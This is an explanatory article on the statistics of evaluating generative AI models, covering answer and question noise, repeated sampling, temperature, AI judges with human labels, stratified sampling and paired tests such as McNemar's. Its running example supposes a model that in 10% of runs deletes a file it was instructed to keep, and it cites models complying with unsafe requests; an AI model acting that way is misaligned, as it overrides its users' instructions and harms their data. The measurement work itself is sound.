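# Variance reduction and statistical power when evaluating stochastic generative models

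## Where the randomness in an evaluation score comes from

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images or actions. Most do so partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. An evaluation turns these outputs into a score, such as the share of maths problems a model solves or the share of harmful requests it refuses, so the score can vary too. Variance reduction methods make a score vary less for a given amount of testing. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Both matter most when someone has changed a model, its prompt or the software around it and wants to know whether the change had an effect.

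Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs of a test scenario, for example by deleting a file it was instructed to keep. A team runs the scenario 50 times, applies a fix that has no effect, and runs it 50 more times. The misbehaviour rate in 50 runs has a standard deviation (its typical distance from its average) of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. Both measurements have this standard deviation, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(4.2² + 4.2²), or 6 points. Even though the fix does nothing, a drop at least as large as from 10% to 4%, or from five bad runs to two, occurs in about one in five such comparisons.

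### From a prompt to a score

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts those numbers into probabilities. The software then picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, so a token with probability 0.7 is picked about seven times in ten. It adds that token to the input and repeats the process.

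A setting called temperature controls how much the draw matters. If the model gives token k the number z_k, then at temperature T its probability is

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 84% and 16% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

Most image generators work differently but have the same property. They start with random noise and refine it step by step into a picture, and a number called the seed determines the starting noise. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (Zhang, Liu and Hong, 2026) reports large differences between seeds in image quality and in how well the image matches the prompt.

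A grader marks each output, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the score is the average of the marks. Averaging over a few hundred tasks removes only part of the randomness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents (models that use software tools over many steps) on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each of twelve combinations of model, supporting software and temperature ten times. The best and worst scores for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing changed between runs. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small early differences grew into different strategies for solving the problem.

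Scores on single tasks vary much more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model attempted the same task three times from an identical starting state, and its scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679.

Whether a model refuses a harmful prompt can also vary between samples. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four fairly small models on 876 harmful prompts, using five seeds at each temperature. At a fixed temperature, between 5% and 24% of the prompts received different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full compliance) across seeds, depending on the model and the temperature. Some of this variation came from the AI judge that labelled the responses. Still, an evaluator who ran each prompt only once would not have detected the variation.

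### Other sources of randomness

Model outputs usually still vary at temperature 0, although in theory they shouldn't. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, the main reason is that servers process many users' requests together in batches of varying size. The batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round intermediate results, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Occasionally this changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The company asked one model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding agents they tested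 varied at least as much from run to run at temperature 0 as at the usual settings.

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared different memory and processor limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The same model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Repeating the test on one set-up would not average this difference away, and a reader who doesn't know the limits behind two published scores cannot separate it from a difference between models. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates drifted with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but it has not measured that effect.

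Many tests of customer-service agents use a second language model to play the customer. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept the agent fixed and tried seven models as the simulated user on 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. They ran each task only once per simulator, so some of the 15.2-point spread is due to chance. A rough calculation suggests that chance alone would typically spread seven such averages by no more than about six points, so most of the spread appears to come from the choice of simulator.

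AI judges add noise, and the amount depends heavily on what they judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, repeated its judge's gradings ten times on samples of 200 answers. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the gap between good and bad models, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had judges repeat their verdicts on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. The most consistent judge on this test, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

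Training is also random, because a seed determines the order of the training data and some of the model's initial values. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave a small model the same additional training five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the resulting models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, though part of that range may come from the sampling of answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, in a similar experiment with a 1,000-question benchmark, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the error from the choice of questions. Somebody deciding whether to release one finished model can ignore this variation, but it matters for any claim that a training method makes models safer, because a second run of the same method might have given a different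 model and a different result.

### Answer noise and question noise

For a single finished model, most of this randomness falls into two categories. Answer noise is the variation in score between sampled outputs of the same model on the same question. Evaluators usually include randomness in the judge or the environment in answer noise, because it also appears when they rerun the same question. Question noise is the variation that comes from which questions are sampled from the population. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise.

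The mathematics is short. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on question i as

s_i = x_i + ε_i,

where x_i is the model's average score on that question over unlimited attempts and ε_i is the luck of the particular attempt, with variance σ_i². If the questions are a random sample from a large population, the law of total variance gives

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ_i²].

The first term on the right is question noise. Some questions are harder than others, so x differs between them. The second term is answer noise, averaged over questions. With n independent questions, the variance of the average score is Var(s) / n.

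Suppose half the questions in a population are easy, and the model gets each of them right 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and it gets each right 30% of the time. Its true average is 60%. Both kinds of question lie 0.3 away from that average, so Var(x) = 0.3² = 0.09. The answer variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on an easy question and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on a hard one, which averages to 0.15. The total is 0.24. On a test of 100 questions, answer noise alone would move the score by about 3.9 points, question noise alone by 3.0, and the two together by 4.9. (Variances add; standard deviations don't, which is why the last figure is not 6.9.)

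Whether 3.9 or 4.9 is the right figure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the evaluator cares only about these 100 questions, the figure is 3.9, which counts only answer noise, because the questions would be the same next time. Wang's example is a driving test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to know the listed answers. More often the questions represent a larger class of tasks, so both kinds of noise count and the figure is 4.9. Wang imagines 100 true/false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, and neither model ever changes its answers. Rerunning the test would always give the same scores, since there is no answer noise. But with a fresh set of questions each score would typically move by about 5, so B's lead of two is no reason to expect it to score higher again.

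*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Evaluators often report a single number without saying which they mean. The usual error formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, suits generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, as NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out. A difference between two models can therefore be reliable on the fixed set of questions but inconclusive for similar questions.

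The estimate for the model that misbehaves in 10% of runs had only answer noise, because every run began from the same scenario. More runs would make the estimate for that scenario more precise, but they wouldn't measure how the rate changes in other scenarios, which a safety team usually cares about too. Asking each question several times reduces answer noise, but reducing question noise requires more questions.

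### The terms of a statistical test

The standard error of an estimate is the typical distance between the estimate and the value it would approach with unlimited data. For an average of n independent scores, the standard error is √(Var(s) / n). The standard error of the difference between the two misbehaviour rates was 6 points.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If many teams repeated the same experiment, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. People commonly misread this as a 95% chance that the true value lies inside the one interval they have. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a 2026 review of 55 studies, found that such misreadings were widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

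The null hypothesis is that the change had no effect. By convention, evaluators call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A false positive is a significant result when there is no effect, and a false negative is a nonsignificant result when there is one. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when there is an effect of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. A formula relates it to the number of questions and the amount of noise.

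With 50 runs before the fix and 50 after, the standard test for comparing two proportions has little power. If the fix halved the true rate of misbehaviour, from 10% to 5%, the test would find a significant improvement only about one time in seven. If the fix eliminated the misbehaviour, the test would find a significant improvement about 75% of the time. Even the largest possible improvement therefore falls short of the usual 80% power.

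Failing to detect an effect therefore doesn't show that there is none. Suppose the team counts five bad runs before the fix and five after. The estimated difference is zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 percentage points in each direction. That interval includes both the possibility that the fix eliminated the bad behavior and the possibility that it doubled its rate.

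## Reducing noise in one model's score

Doubling the number of questions halves the variance of a score. But good questions are expensive to write and some benchmarks are small, so evaluators also look for ways to get a more precise score from the questions they have.

### Asking each question several times

If a model answers question i independently K times, the average of its marks still centres on x_i, but the variance due to luck falls from σ_i² to σ_i² / K. The difficulty of the question stays the same. Averaging over n questions gives

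Var(average score) = (Var(x) + E[σ_i²] / K) / n.

Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance of such a spread is 1/12. The answer variance on a question is x(1 − x), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The variance per question is then:

| Answers per question (K) | Question noise | Answer noise | Total | Reduction from K = 1 |
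|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | none |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/12 | 1/36 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 | 2/3 |

The second answer removes a third of the variance. The next four together remove only another two ninths.

Repeated runs can reduce variance much less on real benchmarks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. They calculated the ratio of the variance with one answer per problem to the variance with unlimited answers, which is 1 + E[σ_i²] / Var(x). This ratio is 3 in Miller's example, but its median across their models was 1.34. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the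 model with the most answer noise, compared with 42% in Miller's example, because on about 80% of problems a model either passed all five times or failed all five times. They used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and repetition would reduce the variance more with a higher temperature or more problems of medium difficulty.

This ceiling applies when the questions are a sample from a larger population. For a fixed list, the variance is only E[σ_i²] / (nK), and increasing K can bring it as close to zero as desired. When the questions are a sample, the K answers to each question form a cluster, so the analyst should average them into one score rather than count them as K independent results.

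### Dividing a budget between questions and answers

Suppose a new question costs c_q to write and check, and each answer costs c_a to generate and grade. A budget B then pays for n = B / (c_q + K c_a) questions, and the variance becomes

(Var(x) + E[σ_i²] / K) × (c_q + K c_a) / B.

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on K. The term K c_a Var(x) grows with K, because money spent on repeats is not available for new questions. The term c_q E[σ_i²] / K shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the formula that Zhou and colleagues use:

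K* = √( (E[σ_i²] / Var(x)) × (c_q / c_a) ).

For the population of easy and hard questions in the previous section, with question noise of 0.09 and answer noise of 0.15, K* is about 5.8 if a question costs $20 and an answer $1. A budget of $2,000 pays for 95 questions with one answer each, which gives a standard error of 5.0 points, or 76 questions with six answers each, which gives 3.9. With twenty answers each, it pays for only 50 questions, and the standard error rises to 4.4. The number of answers matters little near the optimum, since three per question gives a standard error of 4.0.

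If there are more free questions than the budget can cover, it is best to ask as many different questions as possible, once each. On the LeetCode problems, where answer noise was small, asking each problem more than once would be worthwhile only if a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer. Five answers per problem would be optimal only if a problem cost 88 times as much as an answer.

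A few repeats are useful even when they add little precision, because an evaluator with one answer per question cannot tell answer noise from question noise. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three answers per question, which is enough for a rough estimate of both.

Repeats can also justify a narrower confidence interval on a fixed list of tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider an evaluator who plans five runs of each of 880 coding tasks but can do only 1,100 of those 4,400 runs. Their method runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then counts how often the two runs of a task disagree. If they rarely disagree, the missing runs cannot change the score much. The resulting intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly chosen runs in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.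 Cheng and colleagues also prove that without any repeats, a valid interval must stay wide even if the model gets the same result on every run of a task, because the evaluator has no evidence that it does.

### Using exact probabilities

When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the evaluator can use the model's probability for the correct answer as the score instead of sampling. If the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.7, which is the average that unlimited resampling would approach. This removes answer noise. In Miller's example, it cuts the variance by two thirds and requires computing one token per question.

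The method fails when the model reasons in text before it answers. The chance of a correct answer is then an average over every piece of reasoning the model might write, weighted by how likely each one is, and there are far too many to list. The evaluator can still compute the probability of the final letter after one particular piece of reasoning, but most of the randomness comes from which reasoning the model happened to write. For example, if a model reasons correctly 70% of the time, and picks the right letter with probability 99% after correct reasoning and 1% after faulty reasoning, recording the final probability instead of the sampled letter would remove only about 5% of the answer noise.

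Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) therefore recommends using token probabilities when the model answers without step-by-step reasoning, and repeated sampling when it reasons step by step. Repeated sampling is also the only option when a provider doesn't disclose token probabilities. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, supports it through the "epochs" setting.

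### Why lowering the temperature is a poor substitute

Setting the temperature to 0 also removes answer noise, at least in theory, but Miller advises against doing it for that purpose. In his example, a true/false test, the probability of a correct answer is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every question with a probability above 0.5 becomes a certain success and every question below 0.5 a certain failure. Answer noise falls from 1/6 to zero, but question noise rises from 1/12 to 1/4 because the probabilities now differ much more between questions.

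The total variance is 1/4 both before and after. The evaluator gains nothing over one sample per question at temperature 1, and can no longer reduce the variance towards 1/12 by sampling each question repeatedly.

This happens because a single pass/fail mark with average μ always has variance μ(1 − μ), however that variance divides between questions and answers. Lowering the temperature can change the total variance only by changing μ, the quantity the evaluator wants to measure. In another of Miller's examples, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The average score is 2/3 at temperature 1 but 3/4 at temperature 0, because three quarters of the questions have probabilities above 0.5. With 1,000 questions, the temperature-0 score would have a standard error of 1.4 points but would overestimate the temperature-1 score by 8 points.

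The distortion can hide the misbehaviour a safety test is meant to find. If a model's misbehaviour depends on one token that has a probability of 10%, a test at temperature 0 will never find it. The effect is harder to predict with longer outputs. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) compared scores at temperature 0 with averages over 50 sampled answers per prompt and found noticeable differences. In its simulations, even a modest number of sampled answers gave a better estimate of the model's chance of being correct than the single temperature-0 answer. Testing at temperature 0 makes sense if people will use the model at that setting.

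### Graded scores

Among scores between 0 and 1 with the same average, pass/fail marks have the largest variance. (A score s in that range satisfies s² ≤ s, so its variance E[s²] − μ² is at most μ − μ².) Partial credit therefore reduces noise. Suppose a coding agent passes 60% of tasks, which gives a variance of 0.24. If the evaluator instead records the share of unit tests the agent's code passes on each task, and these shares are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, the average is still 60% but the variance is 0.053. Pass/fail marking would need 4.5 times as many tasks to reach the same standard error.

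A smaller standard error helps only if the graded score also responds to the change under study. Suppose a new prompt raises the pass rate by 6 points but the average share of unit tests passed by only 2. The pass/fail effect is then 0.12 standard deviations and the graded effect is 0.09, so the change would be easier to detect with the pass/fail score despite its larger variance. The two scores also measure different things, since a program that passes nine of ten unit tests may be useless to the person who needs it.

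A scale with more points doesn't guarantee a more precise measurement. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Thonet and colleagues in which GPT-4 marked answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human marks, its scores fell into only three distinct groups: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* therefore uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2.

### Combining a cheap judge with a few human labels

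Many outputs have no answer key, and human grading is slow and expensive. An AI judge can mark thousands of responses cheaply, but its systematic errors bias the average mark, and judging more responses makes that average more precise without removing the bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the judge's average mark approaches 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ). A model with a true accuracy of 20% would score 42%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% would score 87%.

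A control variate is a second measurement that an analyst uses to cancel some of the noise in the first. Let z be the human mark on a response, ẑ the judge's mark on the same response, and m the judge's average mark over all responses. The adjusted mark is

z − α(ẑ − m),

where α is a number that the analyst chooses. The term in brackets averages to zero, so the adjusted marks have the same expected average as the human marks, however biased the judge is. The adjustment works by detecting lucky samples. If the judge's marks on the human-labelled responses are higher than its marks on the whole set, the labelled responses were probably better than average, and the estimate should come down.

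The variance of the adjusted mark is

Var(z) − 2α Cov(z, ẑ) + α² Var(ẑ).

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = Cov(z, ẑ) / Var(ẑ). Substituting this value leaves a variance of

(1 − ρ²) Var(z),

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge marks. A correlation of 0.3 removes 9% of the variance, 0.5 removes 25%, 0.7 removes 49% and 0.9 removes 81%.

Suppose humans compare 200 pairs of responses from two models and prefer the first model's response in 55% of them. The judge prefers it in 60% of the same 200 pairs, but in 57% of the full set of 5,000. If human and judge preferences have a correlation of 0.5 and roughly equal variances, α is about 0.5, so the estimate becomes 55 − 0.5 × (60 − 57) = 53.5%. The standard error falls from 3.5 points to 3.1, about the same as with 260 human labels and no judge.

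Prediction-powered inference is a general framework for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. In its basic form, the analyst averages the judge's marks on N unlabelled responses, then adds the average difference between human and judge on n labelled ones. As Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show, the variance of this estimate is

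Var(ẑ) / N + Var(z − ẑ) / n.

The basic form gives the judge full weight (α = 1), which can make the estimate noisier than using human labels alone. If human and judge marks have equal variances, then Var(z − ẑ) = 2(1 − ρ) Var(z), which exceeds Var(z) whenever the correlation ρ is below 0.5. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight from the data. With the ideal weight, it amounts to the control variate above and can't do worse than human labels alone. Both versions require the labelled responses to be a random sample of the responses to which the estimate applies.

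### How many labels a judge saves

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured the savings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' responses, and on MT-Bench. Judges used without further training saved between 8.3% and 12.2% of human labels on Chatbot Arena and between 5.7% and 11.9% on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 saving the most on both. A much smaller model saved even more after extra training on human votes about other models, reaching 24.8% on Chatbot Arena and 12.6% on MT-Bench. The actual reduction in error closely matched the ρ² formula, so an evaluator can estimate the saving from a small pilot before paying for the full set of labels.

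Newer judges may not do much better on this kind of data. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences in a large public dataset from the same website. For a simple choice between two evenly matched models, that rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 and a saving of about 13%. Part of the disagreement probably comes from noise in the human votes. The paper trains a classifier to predict where the judge and humans will agree, and uses the judge's marks only there.

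The gain from using a judge also has a theoretical limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's marks are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers are, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so adding the judge's marks can at best give the precision of twice as many labels. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's marks are also 90% correct. Even if the judge catches every wrong answer, its mistakes are all false alarms, so half of the answers it rejects are right and ρ² is 0.44.

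In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong judges assessed a much weaker model. Replacing the judge's yes/no verdict with the probability it gave to the model's answer helped consistently, but not enough to raise the gain above two for the strongest models. The proof assumes that judging is about as hard as answering, so larger gains are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

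A judge can agree with human labels most of the time and still be useless, especially when failures are rare. Suppose 95% of a model's responses are safe, and a judge labels a random 5% of all responses unsafe without reading them. It will agree with the human labels about 90% of the time, and its average score will be right. But its correlation with the human labels is zero, so using it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

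Whether a judge is worth using also depends on cost. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of responses to send to the expensive rater. If H is the expensive mark, G the cheap one, and c_H and c_G their costs, the share is

√( (c_G / c_H) × E[(H − G)²] / (Var(H) − E[(H − G)²]) ).

Suppose half of the responses are good, the judge errs on 10% of them, and a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge's mark. Under the formula, humans then label about 8% of responses, and the evaluation costs half as much as human labelling alone for the same precision. If the judge errs on more than about a quarter of the responses, it is best to use human labels alone. That rule would exclude GPT-5.2 as a judge on the arena votes. However, the rule assumes full weight on the judge's marks, and using them with a smaller weight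 would still save a little.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested a policy that collects expensive labels more often where the cheap rater's predictions are less certain. In one comparison on Chatbot Arena data, it reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the usual budget. The expensive rater in that test was a majority vote of ten answers from another language model, and the cheap rater was trained to predict that model's votes, so savings on human labels may well be smaller.

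An alternative is to correct the judge's score directly from its error rates. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of correct responses and rejects a share q₀ of incorrect ones, then an average mark p implies a true accuracy of

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In Lee and colleagues' example, this corrects the judge's 42% to the true 20%. Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies the noise, and a less accurate judge would magnify it more. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of several judges on Chatbot Arena and found none yet accurate enough for this method to beat human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than this correction when there are many labels. The correction's advantage is that it remains valid when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled responses and the test set,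 as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model can give badly wrong results, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He scored judges by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When he reused one model's error rates for both, a comparison gave a confident result in the wrong direction. PPI++ avoids this problem but needs human labels for each model tested.

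Researchers often skip the correction if their judge agrees well with humans. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that skipping it inflates false positives, and that for many common measures of agreement the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". His rules of thumb are to collect at least 15 human labels and to use a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and never if it is below 0.2. Most of the judges that Zhou, Song and Zanette tested would fail that standard. Arawjo's advice is for small evaluations, where an analyst must estimate the weight from few labels and a 10% saving is hard to achieve.

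### Sampling questions by group

A random sample of questions may contain too many easy ones by chance. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the questions into groups (strata) and drawing a set number from each. If group h makes up a share W_h of the population, and its n_h sampled scores have a standard deviation of S_h, the estimate is the weighted average of the group averages. Its variance is

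Σ_h W_h² S_h² / n_h.

The simplest design draws from each group in proportion to its size, which removes the noise due to differences between groups. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) restates a textbook theorem that this design is never worse than simple random sampling from a large population. In the population where the model gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, drawing 100 questions at random gave a standard error of 4.9 points. Drawing exactly 50 of each kind reduces it to 3.9, because the share of hard questions no longer varies by chance.

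Neyman allocation goes further by putting more questions in groups where scores vary more. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives it by minimising Σ_h W_h² S_h² / n_h for a fixed total n. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each n_h equals the same constant, so W_h² S_h² / n_h² is the same in every group and n_h is proportional to W_h S_h. In the example, this gives 40 easy questions and 60 hard ones. The standard error falls only from 3.9 to 3.8 because the two groups have fairly similar standard deviations.

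The gain is larger when failures concentrate in a small group. Suppose a model fails in 1% of ordinary scenarios, which make up 90% of the population, and in 30% of risky ones, which make up the other 10%. The overall failure rate is 3.9%. With 500 scenarios, simple random sampling estimates this rate with a standard error of 0.87 points, and proportional sampling reduces the error to 0.77. Neyman allocation tests about 170 risky scenarios instead of 50, which reduces it to 0.61. Simple random sampling would need about 1,000 scenarios to reach the same standard error.

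In practice, evaluators don't know the standard deviations in advance. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimates them with a smaller model. On a corrected version of MMLU, the squared error was about 91% of that of simple random sampling with proportional sampling, and about 84% with the approximate Neyman allocation. These gains are much smaller than in the invented examples, probably because the groups were only weak predictors of the larger model's mistakes.

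*TS-Neyman* (2026) instead estimates each group's standard deviation during the test. It draws a plausible value for each group's variance from a probability distribution, so a group with no failures so far can still receive more tests. If it used the observed standard deviation directly, a group whose first ten scenarios all passed would have an estimate of zero and get no further tests, even if it contained rare failures.

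The same principle applies to human labels. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) uses Neyman allocation to decide how many items humans should label in each group when every item has a machine score.

### Small selected subsets

Some evaluators save money by picking a small set of questions that reproduced the full benchmark's scores for earlier models. Stratified sampling instead draws questions at random, giving each a known chance of selection, so the analyst can weight the results correctly and calculate a standard error. With a hand-picked subset, most questions have no chance of selection, and nothing guarantees that the subset will track the full benchmark for a new model.

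Suppose questions about chemistry make up 10% of a benchmark but 20% of the subset. The subset score will still be close to the full score if models are about as good at chemistry as at everything else. But if a new model improves by 30 points on chemistry and nowhere else, its full score rises by 3 points and its subset score by 6. Repeating the subset many times would make the estimate more precise without removing this error. Zhou, Song and Zanette add that representative questions are easier to find in a maths benchmark than among the varied prompts of real users. Cheng and colleagues cite Yauney and colleagues (2026), who recommend plain random samples as a baseline for any such method.

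Evaluators can use earlier models' results without accepting this bias. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses past results to choose the most informative questions, and its confidence intervals remain valid in large samples even if the predictions from those results are poor. In its experiments, the method was as precise as random sampling with up to five times as many questions. The intervals are for the model's score on the existing question bank, so they don't include the question noise that would come from writing a new bank.

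## Comparing two models on the same questions

Evaluators usually want to know whether one model is better than another, or whether a new version of a model misbehaves less than the old one. If both models answer the same questions, their scores share part of their noise. A set of questions that happens to be hard lowers both scores, and much of this effect cancels in the difference between them. A paired comparison uses this by analysing the difference in score on each question.

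### The paired standard error

If two models answer separate random sets of questions, the variances of their average scores add, so the standard error of the difference is

SE_unpaired = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

If they answer the same n questions, the analyst can calculate the difference on each question, d_i = s_A,i − s_B,i, and treat these n differences as the data:

SE_paired = √(Var(d) / n).

The variance of a difference is

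Var(d) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B).

Dividing the first two terms by n gives the unpaired variance. Pairing therefore reduces the variance of the estimated difference by 2 Cov(s_A, s_B) / n. The covariance is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same questions.

Pairing removes the question noise that two models share but none of the answer noise, because the noise in one model's answer is independent of the noise in the other's. Miller shows that the reduction in variance depends only on the covariance between x_A and x_B, the models' average scores on each question. In Miller's example, the scores are exact probabilities, so they have no answer noise. They are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Pairing then cuts the variance per question from 1/6 to 1/9, a reduction of one third.

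Those published figures contain an arithmetic error. Each model's variance is 1/12, so the covariance is 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/24, and the paired variance is 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12. Pairing therefore halves the variance in this example. In general, if the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ. An unpaired test would need 1/(1 − ρ) times as many questions to be equally precise.

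### A worked example

Suppose A and B each answer 500 questions once, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 260 | 40 | 300 |
| A wrong | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 280 | 220 | 500 |

A's accuracy is 60% and B's is 56%. An unpaired test uses only these two percentages and the number of questions, 500. The standard error of the difference is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 500), or 3.1 points. The z-score is the difference divided by this standard error, 4 / 3.1 = 1.3. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 20% of the time.

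For the paired test, d is +1 on 40 questions, −1 on 20 and 0 on the other 440. Its average is 0.04 and the average of its square is 60/500 = 0.12, so Var(d) = 0.12 − 0.04² = 0.1184. The standard error is √(0.1184 / 500), or 1.5 points, and the z-score is 2.6. If the models were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead is 1 to 7 points, compared with −2 to 10 for the unpaired test. The correlation between the two models' scores is 0.76, so an unpaired test would need about 2,050 questions per model to be as precise.

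### McNemar's test and the sign test

The same result follows from a simpler argument. If the models were equally good, each of the 60 questions on which they disagree would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. In 60 tosses, the number of heads has an average of 30 and a standard deviation of √60 / 2 = 3.9. A's 40 wins are 2.58 standard deviations above the average. If b is the number of questions that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right, then

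z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

This is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Its z-score is slightly lower than 2.60 because its variance formula assumes the models are equal, and so does not subtract the squared difference.

The sign test uses exact coin-toss probabilities, which matters when the models disagree on few questions. In the example, it gives a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the models are equal) of 0.013, compared with 0.010 from the formula. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common compromise, the continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c. Its statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), which gives a p-value of 0.014 in the example.

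*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls the two kinds of disagreement "fixes" and "breaks". In its example, a new method fixes eight of 20 items and breaks one, and the two methods agree on the other 11. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.04. If one of the fixes had been a break, making seven fixes and two breaks, the p-value would have been 0.18 and the result would not have been significant.

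The choice between the exact and approximate versions can also determine whether a small gap is significant, even on a large benchmark. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examines a gap of 0.46 percentage points between two models on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a benchmark of common sense. The models disagreed on roughly 550 questions, and one had a net lead of 46. The approximate test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054. In Kotawala's simulations, the exact test was slightly more conservative, with a typical power of 76% compared with 79%. An evaluator should choose the version before seeing the results.

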